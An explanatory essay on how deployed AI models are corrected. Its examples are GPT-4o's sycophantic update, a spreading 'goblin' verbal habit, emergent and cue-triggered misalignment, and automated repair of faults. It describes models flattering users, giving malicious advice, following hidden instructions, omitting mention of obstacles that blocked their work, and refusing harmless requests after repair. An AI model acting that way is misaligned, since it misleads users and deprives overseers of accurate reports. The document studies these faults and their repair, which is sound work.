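A chat model starts as a network that has learned to predict text. Its developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then train it with reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight developers give each signal shapes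 the model's behaviour.

A language model in public use counts as a deployed agent because its answers affect real people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Each version does not change, but the company keeps training new ones. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. A correction may therefore have to change both the version in use and the training that produces the next one.

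### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

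Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while two new signals each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If one new signal has a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still wins:

honest: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725

flattering: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6

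If the two new signals each get a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.65. Testing either signal separately would not have revealed this. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results from automated tests of maths, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them. Some expert testers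 said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday the model's tendency to flatter was obvious. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the text that it places before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. Changing this text can alter a frozen model's behaviour immediately, but it doesn't change the weights, so the tendency to flatter was still in them. OpenAI didn't publish any measurement of how well the change worked.

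On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The rollback removed the fault along with everything else in the update.

A rollback couldn't reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Neither step changed the reward, so repeating the same training would probably have produced another sycophantic model. OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

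### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's next well-documented fault was much less harmful but took longer to trace. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

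The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt asking for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The prompt could explain some of this. To look for another cause, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare responses the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding Nerdy tended to give higher scores to responses with creature words.

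Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same weights with or without the prompt, so training in one case can change its behaviour in the other, just as training the delivery robot in corridors changed its speed at the dock. Later versions could also learn the habit through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reused some of the model's responses as examples. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further signs of the habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

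OpenAI doesn't describe training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is indirect. But the explanation fits the fact that the behaviour was concentrated in one personality and also spread beyond it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These last two steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex which, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

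### Correcting a model with instructions

An added instruction is the easiest of these fixes to apply. It needs no training, takes effect immediately and is easy to remove. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instructions about goblins, which lets users bring back the goblin references because the habit is still in the model's weights.

An instruction works only where it is present, so the one in Codex does not affect GPT-5.5 in other products. Like a steering vector, the instruction makes some responses less likely but does not rule them out. An output filter could block a word completely, but blocking every mention of frogs would ruin answers about biology.

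OpenAI still uses this method, including for more serious faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use the models without those instructions have more reason to check whether a task is finished.

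### Does fine-tuning repair bad behaviour or spread it?

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights, but it can also make the model worse in unexpected ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the reward favoured wrong answers, so a badly designed reward could cause the fault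 without anyone writing a bad example.

The researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced it. They think GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a bad character is an easy way to make wrong answers about cars more likely, but the same character also gives bad answers about money.

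The researchers then tried to repair the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. Each copy received 35 updates of four examples, or 140 examples in total, about 2% of the number that had caused the fault. On the main test, 0.1% of answers were still misaligned after training on secure code and 0.5% after training on health advice.

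The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours took much longer to fade, and some hadn't returned to normal after 180 updates. In the copy trained on the health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level. That copy was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original subject reverse the bad training, while good examples from another subject mainly stop it from affecting other behaviour.

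Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make an existing fault worse. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas, such as advice to vulnerable users. After the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary human-written answers, it gave these harmful answers more often.

### Faults that return in the right context

A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models did well on standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained a cue from the code training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

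An innocuous cue can trigger misalignment. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o in a single round on a mix of good recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20% of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even so, good examples often removed the misalignment in ordinary conversation and made it less frequent when a cue was present.

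*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives broader support for repair by fine-tuning. It covers 144 combinations of bad and good training data for each of three open models, and misalignment was low after most repairs. However, the test used general questions in ordinary language, which may not contain the cues that trigger a hidden fault.

Some of the fastest repairs may also come from incidental differences between the good and bad training examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared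 and the model no longer resisted the second round. They studied only one model in detail, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but it is a good reason to check that good and bad examples differ only in the behaviour being corrected.

An operator who repairs a model by fine-tuning should test it on prompts that resemble the bad data as well as on ordinary ones. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the bad training, if one exists, avoids the problem.

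### Repairing ten existing faults

Unlike emergent misalignment, which researchers create on purpose, the ten faults studied in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) were already present in small open models. They included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 designed the repairs by proposing a training method, running it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, checking the scores and trying again.

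Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%

A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Nearly two-thirds of the agents' methods used a KL penalty or replayed ordinary examples to protect these skills.

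Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The repairs still helped when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Sycophancy was at the bottom of that range, at 26%. When the agents could only train the model to copy example answers of their choice, they closed 4.5% of the gap. Letting them also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. The best method used a steering vector to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate that copy. This training turns the vector's temporary change to the activations into a lasting change to the weights. Each figure comes from one search on one 2-billion-parameter model,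 so they give only a rough comparison of the methods.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents saw only one benchmark for hidden instructions, they closed 71% of the gap on it. They closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third the model did worse than before the repair, widening the gap by 12%.

The most common side effect was refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues studied this in two larger models, where the agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The scores in the table, out of 100, combine how many behaviours improved and by how much.

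| Model | Versions tested | Rejected | Rejected at least partly for refusing too much | Best accepted score | Best rejected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 340 | 73 | 69 | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 227 | 90 | 84 | 38.7 | 54.4 |

Every rejected version that scored higher on safety than the best accepted one refused too often. The four highest-scoring versions of the 72-billion-parameter model had also become worse at school arithmetic. An operator who looked only at the safety scores would have chosen one of these. Reducing one kind of harm rarely made another significantly worse, so the main conflict was between safety scores and usefulness.

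Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap in a simulated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults the agents were working on, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

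The researchers checked only a few abilities, and a repair could have damaged others. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies keep training their models after fixing a fault, and the goblins spread through later training of this kind.

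## How can a change be tested before release, and when does the law require new approval?

An operator can often estimate how a changed agent will perform before letting it act, using the old agent's records. This is off-policy evaluation. The simplest version, importance sampling, averages the recorded returns after giving each one a weight:

estimated return = average of [ π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) × return ]

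The weight is above 1 for actions the new policy takes more often than the old one did, and below 1 for actions it takes less often.

Suppose the delivery robot's old policy took the aisle with a probability of 90%, and its last 100 trips were 90 through the aisle and 10 by the outer route. The operator subtracts the 3-point penalty from the recorded aisle trips, so they return 3 and the outer trips return 4. The old policy averages 3.1. A new policy would take the aisle 80% of the time, so each aisle trip has a weight of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 and each outer trip a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2:

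(90 × 0.89 × 3 + 10 × 2 × 4) / 100 ≈ 3.2

This matches the new policy's true average and required no new trips by the robot. If the operator had forgotten the penalty, the same calculation would have given 5.6 for the new policy and 5.8 for the old one, so the change would have looked like a mistake.

### Why large changes need more evidence

The operator actually wants the robot to take the aisle on only 10% of trips. The weights are then 0.11 and 9, and the estimate is 3.9, which is again correct. But almost all of that estimate comes from ten outer trips, and there could easily have been 7 or 13 of them by chance. The estimate for the small change would then have been 3.0 or 3.4, while the estimate for the large change would have been 2.8 or 5.0, even though neither route is worth more than 4.

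| New policy | KL divergence from old policy | Weights (aisle, outer) | Estimate | 95% interval from 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 80%, outer 20% | 0.04 | 0.89, 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Aisle 10%, outer 90% | 1.76 | 0.11, 9 | 3.9 | 1.8 to 6.0 |

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using such intervals to decide whether to release a policy. A narrow interval above the old policy's value supports release, while a wide one means there isn't enough data. For the large change, 100 trips are too few, since the new policy could be much worse than 3.1. With 1,000 trips, the interval shrinks to between 3.2 and 4.6, which is enough to support release. For the small change, 100 trips are enough to rule out a serious loss but not to show an improvement.

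Long episodes make this much harder. In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022), an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its actions, and under some assumptions the variance grows exponentially with the episode's length. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of live trials by dividing the number of records by the average squared weight. For a single choice, the robot's 100 records are equivalent to about 90 trials of the small change and 12 of the large one. With ten such choices per episode, 100 records would be equivalent to 35 trials of the small change, but matching one trial of the large change would take over a billion records.

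If the old robot never took the outer route, the formula divides by zero and the records contain nothing about that route. A little exploration before the change therefore makes the change easier to check. The operator also needs to know how likely the old policy was to take each action. Most methods assume this is known, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), so logging the probability along with the action is worthwhile.

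Capping the weights reduces the effect of chance. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses capped weights to keep exploration within a limit on lost reward. But capping also biases the estimate. With a cap of 3, the estimate for the robot's large change would be about 1.5 instead of 3.9. Underestimating the return is at least cautious, but the same cap would make an accident rate look too low if most accidents happened on the route the old policy seldom took.

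In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a network on artificial decision problems to predict a policy's return from records. They tested it in four small domains, one of them partly based on clinical data. They still describe accurate estimation as difficult when data are limited and the new policy favours states and actions that rarely appear in the data.

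### Simulation, shadow running and staged release

A simulator can run the new policy for thousands of episodes, including dangerous ones, without hurting anyone. It can also test actions the old policy never took. But it can't reveal a problem its designers left out, such as a floor that becomes slippery when wet.

In shadow running, the new policy receives live inputs and the software records what it would do, while the old policy stays in control. This can expose crashes, slow responses and strange choices in real conditions, but not the consequences of those choices. Even if the robot's new policy chose the outer route at the base every time, the old policy would still drive the robot into the aisle, so the test would never show how the new policy handles a pallet on the outer route. A company can also have a new language model answer recorded prompts, but the records don't include users'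 reactions to the new answers.

A staged release gives the new policy control for a small share of users or machines, then increases the share if the results are good. This measures real consequences and limits the number of people a fault can affect, but it can miss rare faults. If 300 trips pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 accident-free trips is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Some faults also appear only at full scale. For example, a whole fleet of robots may block the outer route even if a single robot causes no trouble there. A trial also detects only what its operators measure, as OpenAI found when real users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

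Facebook's Horizon platform combined several of these checks for an agent that decides whether to send a notification. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the platform uses estimates from the old system's logs to choose which policies to test online. A policy that passes this check serves a fraction of users and retrains daily on the data it generates. It does about as well as the old system at first, then improves as it retrains. The operator has to keep testing, because the agent in service a month later is no longer the one that passed the first test.

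### Which changes need a new assessment in the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment before releasing it. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by its Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

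Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user.

Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. A system like Lyft's could count as high-risk in the EU if it allocated work according to drivers' individual behaviour. Its provider could document how the value estimates will keep updating and within what limits. Replacing the reward would probably fall outside that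 description, unless the provider had planned for it too.

It is unclear how precise the description has to be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

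*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The first significant change to an exempt system could be very expensive because it brings the whole system under the rules. This gives providers a reason to leave a faulty agent alone, or to choose a repair that doesn't count as a design change.

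The delivery robot would come under different rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and requires the European Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43 is not among the articles the Commission must carry over, so robots won't automatically get the exception for learning systems. This may make little difference in practice, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

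A customer can also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known faults and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Modifying a general-purpose model

Separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

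The guidelines use computation as an indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A modifier who cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

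A modifier who crosses the threshold needs to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

Few modifications currently come close to the threshold, as the guidelines state. A company fine-tuning a model that was originally trained on 9 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 3 trillion more to cross the threshold. At 500 tokens each, the 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o misaligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments would total about 3 million tokens, a millionth of that amount. Computation is therefore a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The guidelines describe it as an imperfect proxy for capabilities and require case-by-case assessment. They aren't binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement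 on them.

The threshold doesn't apply to a company that changes its own model. All of the company's later work on the model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not create a new model under this reading. The company still has to keep the model's documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. Models that can only play chess or video games fall outside these rules, however much computation was used to train them.

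### Medical devices in the United States

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan for the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in that plan without a new submission.

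In its final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change and whether it will happen automatically. They also have to set out the data and methods for retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and how updates will reach users. They assess the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device should keep its intended use.

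Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when it estimates a patient's risk at 0.8 or more. Its plan allows thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, provided that the monitor still detects at least 95% of emergencies in a specified test. If the monitor detects 96% with a threshold of 0.85, the manufacturer can make the change without a new submission. If it detects only 94%, the plan does not cover the change. A threshold of 0.95 is outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether that change needs a submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission.

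### A threshold, a fine-tune and a new network

The table applies these rules to three kinds of change. Its entries are inferences from the texts, not decisions by regulators, and the outcome in a real case would depend on the system's documentation and test results.

| Change | High-risk system in the EU | Another company's general-purpose model in the EU | US medical device with a change plan |
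|---|---|---|---|
| New decision threshold | Probably no new assessment if the provider planned the range; otherwise it depends on the effect on compliance | No training computation, so the modifier is unlikely to become a provider | No new submission if the plan covers the range and the device passes the tests |
| Fine-tuning | New assessment if it was unplanned and affects compliance | Usually far below the one-third threshold | No new submission if the plan covers the data, method and tests |
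| Replaced network | Probably a new assessment, unless planned in detail | The company is the provider of the new network if that network is itself a general-purpose model | Probably a new submission, because few plans could specify such a change precisely enough |

The AI Act's introductory text supports the entry for a replaced network, since it gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A rollback should be easier to justify than any of these changes if the earlier version passed an assessment and conditions haven't changed since.

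The legal work a change requires may therefore differ greatly from the work of testing it. If an operator trained a new network to copy the old policy exactly, the KL divergence would be zero and the old records would be excellent evidence about the new network, but it might still need a full assessment. A planned change to one threshold could reverse most of an agent's decisions without needing new approval. Planning ahead also helps only with changes that somebody thought of, and nobody at OpenAI would have planned to remove the goblins before they appeared.

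## How do the costs compare, and why do they depend on the intervention?

Few developers have both modified an agent many times and trained an equivalent one from scratch, so direct comparisons of the two are rare. The best-documented comparison is several years old and concerns OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run that lasted ten months. Meanwhile, the game's publisher released new versions, and the engineers kept adding inputs, actions and neurons to the network. Developers usually retrain from scratch after such changes because the old weights no longer fit. OpenAI instead edited the network so that the changed network behaved as before, then continued training. The engineers called this surgery and did it more than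 twenty times, about once every two weeks.

### How surgery preserves behaviour

Suppose part of a network computes a score from two neurons, a and b:

score = 2a + 3b

To add a third neuron, c, the engineers give it random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero:

score = 2a + 3b + 0 × c

The score is the same as before for every input, so the policy hasn't changed. If c is useful, training moves its outgoing weight away from zero. The incoming weights have to be random because new neurons that start out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical.

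Engineers can add new inputs in a similar way. If the delivery robot got a sensor that detects people, they could connect it with weights of zero. The robot would drive exactly as before until further training changed those weights.

Some changes were harder. When OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, it couldn't set the new weights to zero, because the memory feeds back into itself and the new units would have stayed identical. The engineers instead used small random weights, as large as they could make them without a noticeable loss of skill. They also couldn't remove an obsolete input without changing the policy, so they kept the input and set it to a constant.

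Giving the agent control of a new action caused the most trouble. Previously, a script had decided when to pay to revive a dead character. The network was worse at this than the script at first, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of these bad decisions, so its overall skill fell. The engineers solved this by introducing such changes in a small share of training games and gradually raising the share to 100%.

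### Was starting again cheaper?

By the time of the championship match, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. This figure covers only the processors that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing actions.

OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used to train OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

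This doesn't show that OpenAI should have restarted instead of using surgery. Rerun started with the final version of the game, the final network and a simplified training schedule, all of which the engineers had worked out during the previous ten months. If they had restarted after each of twenty major changes, at two months a time, the project would have taken 40 months and used 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues call the 40-month figure naive, since they would probably have made fewer changes. It also assumes that every restarted agent had to reach the final level of skill before the next change.

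Surgery was also much faster. OpenAI used it to move its agent to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, when there was too little time to retrain from scratch.

Surgery had a hidden drawback, though, because OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower standard than Rerun, which was still improving when the engineers stopped it. Loss of plasticity is one possible reason, but Berner and colleagues didn't test for it. Two months of fresh training might therefore have been worth the money if the engineers had a single change to make and everything else was settled, but it would not have been if they had a new change to make every fortnight.

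### Counting policy changes

For OpenAI Five, most of the expense was in training, but in other settings it is in deploying a new policy. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where experts may have to approve each new policy separately. The paper defines two measures of switching cost. The global cost is the number of times the policy changes. The local cost is the number of states in which the chosen action changes, summed over all policy changes.

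Suppose the delivery robot chooses a direction at 100 places in the warehouse. The operator could overhaul the policy once, changing 40 of these choices, or make three small updates that change 5 choices each. The overhaul has a global cost of 1 and a local cost of 40. The small updates together have a global cost of 3 and a local cost of 15. The overhaul is cheaper if the main expense is getting each new version approved, but the small updates are cheaper if the main expense is testing every altered choice.

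Neither measure accounts for how much each action changes. For a robot that sets its own speed, going from 1 metre per second to 1.1 would count the same as going from 1 to 3. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a paper on computer security, uses a cost that rises with the size of the change.

An agent that learns after every episode could replace its policy a million times in a million episodes. Bai and colleagues avoid this by keeping two sets of action values. The agent updates one set after every episode but chooses its actions with the other, which it refreshes only occasionally. If it refreshed a value on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th visits, and kept doubling the interval, a million visits would lead to only 20 refreshes. Bai and colleagues' intervals grow by a smaller factor, but the local cost still rises only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.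 Their guarantee on regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start, is as good as for a similar agent that updates its policy constantly.

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, reduced the number of switches further. Their algorithm divides K episodes into stages and discards clearly inferior policies at the end of each one. Stage k lasts

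2 × K^(1 − 1/2ᵏ)

episodes, except that the last stage stops when the episodes run out. With a million episodes, there are four stages, of 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 579,000 episodes. With a trillion episodes, there are only five.

They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. In the worst case, if regret is to grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, the global cost must be at least proportional to

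H × S × A × log log T

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Even an algorithm that merely brings its average loss towards zero needs a number of switches proportional to H × S × A.

The double logarithm hardly grows with the number of steps, reaching about 2.4 at 100,000 steps, compared with 11.5 for a single logarithm. But the product in front of it can be large. With 20-step episodes, 50 states and 4 actions, it is 4,000, and each stage of the algorithm may use up to 8,000 policies, more than a hospital could realistically approve. The algorithm also has to examine every policy it hasn't yet discarded, which Qiao and colleagues acknowledge makes it impractical to compute. Even this small example starts with 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Their bounds also apply to agents that start with no knowledge of how their environment works, so they don't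 give the number of switches needed to correct one fault in a trained agent.

Switching costs matter more when conditions change. When rewards can change arbitrarily and the agent sees only the result of the action it took, a switching cost can raise the lowest achievable regret over T steps from the order of √T to T^(2/3), according to *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026). Over a million steps, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants. The increase disappears if the agent can also see what the other actions would have earned.

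Replacing the deployed policy on a fixed schedule can work well in practice. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compares rules for when to replace the policy in use with the one in training. On six simulated robots, replacing it every 1,000 steps cut the number of switches a thousandfold and kept the reward within 20% of what constant updating achieved. This schedule beat both rules taken from theory on the robots and on 56 Atari games, although one of those rules did better in a simulated hospital. The best rule overall replaced the policy once the two networks' activations differed enough.

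Every update also risks making the policy worse. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* proposes a limit on the expected number of such mistakes. If each update had a 5% chance of making the policy worse, a limit of one expected mistake would allow 20 updates. The method updates often when improvements are large compared with the random variation between versions, and otherwise it waits. The analysis covers single decisions, such as which treatment to give a patient, not long sequences of actions.

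### Fewer deployments or less experience

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related measure called deployment efficiency, which concerns the number of different policies an agent uses to collect experience while it learns. Sample efficiency concerns the amount of experience. An agent that collects 200,000 steps with each of five policies uses five deployments and a million steps. Soft actor-critic normally changes its policy after every step, so the same million steps would take a million deployments.

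Matsushima and colleagues' method, BREMEN, learned four simulated movement tasks with only 5 to 10 deployments. After each batch of experience, it learns a model of the environment and trains a new network to imitate the policy that collected the batch. It then improves that network on imagined experience, limiting the KL divergence at each update. However, unrestricted soft actor-critic learned considerably more from the same number of steps. An operator might accept this if each approval is expensive, but perhaps not if the robot is fragile.

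*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formally defines deployment efficiency. Each deployment collects a batch of data of the same preset size, and the aim is to find a nearly optimal policy in as few deployments as possible. Rewards lost along the way don't count, whereas studies of switching cost usually limit this loss, known as regret. Those studies also often let the algorithm choose when to switch policies, which is difficult if preparing a new policy takes weeks.

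Huang and colleagues proved that, for the class of problems they studied, the number of deployments has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the task. Their example is a medical treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, so there is little data on the later stages until doctors deploy a better first stage. A larger batch doesn't solve this unless it is impractically large.

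### Changing a run without stopping it

*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence from language models of how much work a restart can waste. It describes a group of AI agents that supervise another model's reinforcement learning. The agents can make live updates between training steps, changing settings such as the KL penalty, the entropy bonus or the rules for grading answers while keeping the current weights. To change the data or the training code, they must stop the run and resume it from a checkpoint.

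In the main test, on maths problems, the supervisors produced 131 initial proposals for a model with 4 billion parameters. After criticising and combining these, they made 20 changes, 17 of them live, and later withdrew four of them, also by live updates. Tang and colleagues gave a second run to Codex, which made six changes and withdrew three. Codex returned to earlier checkpoints four times, so 122 of its 273 training steps repeated earlier steps, while AutoRL repeated none.

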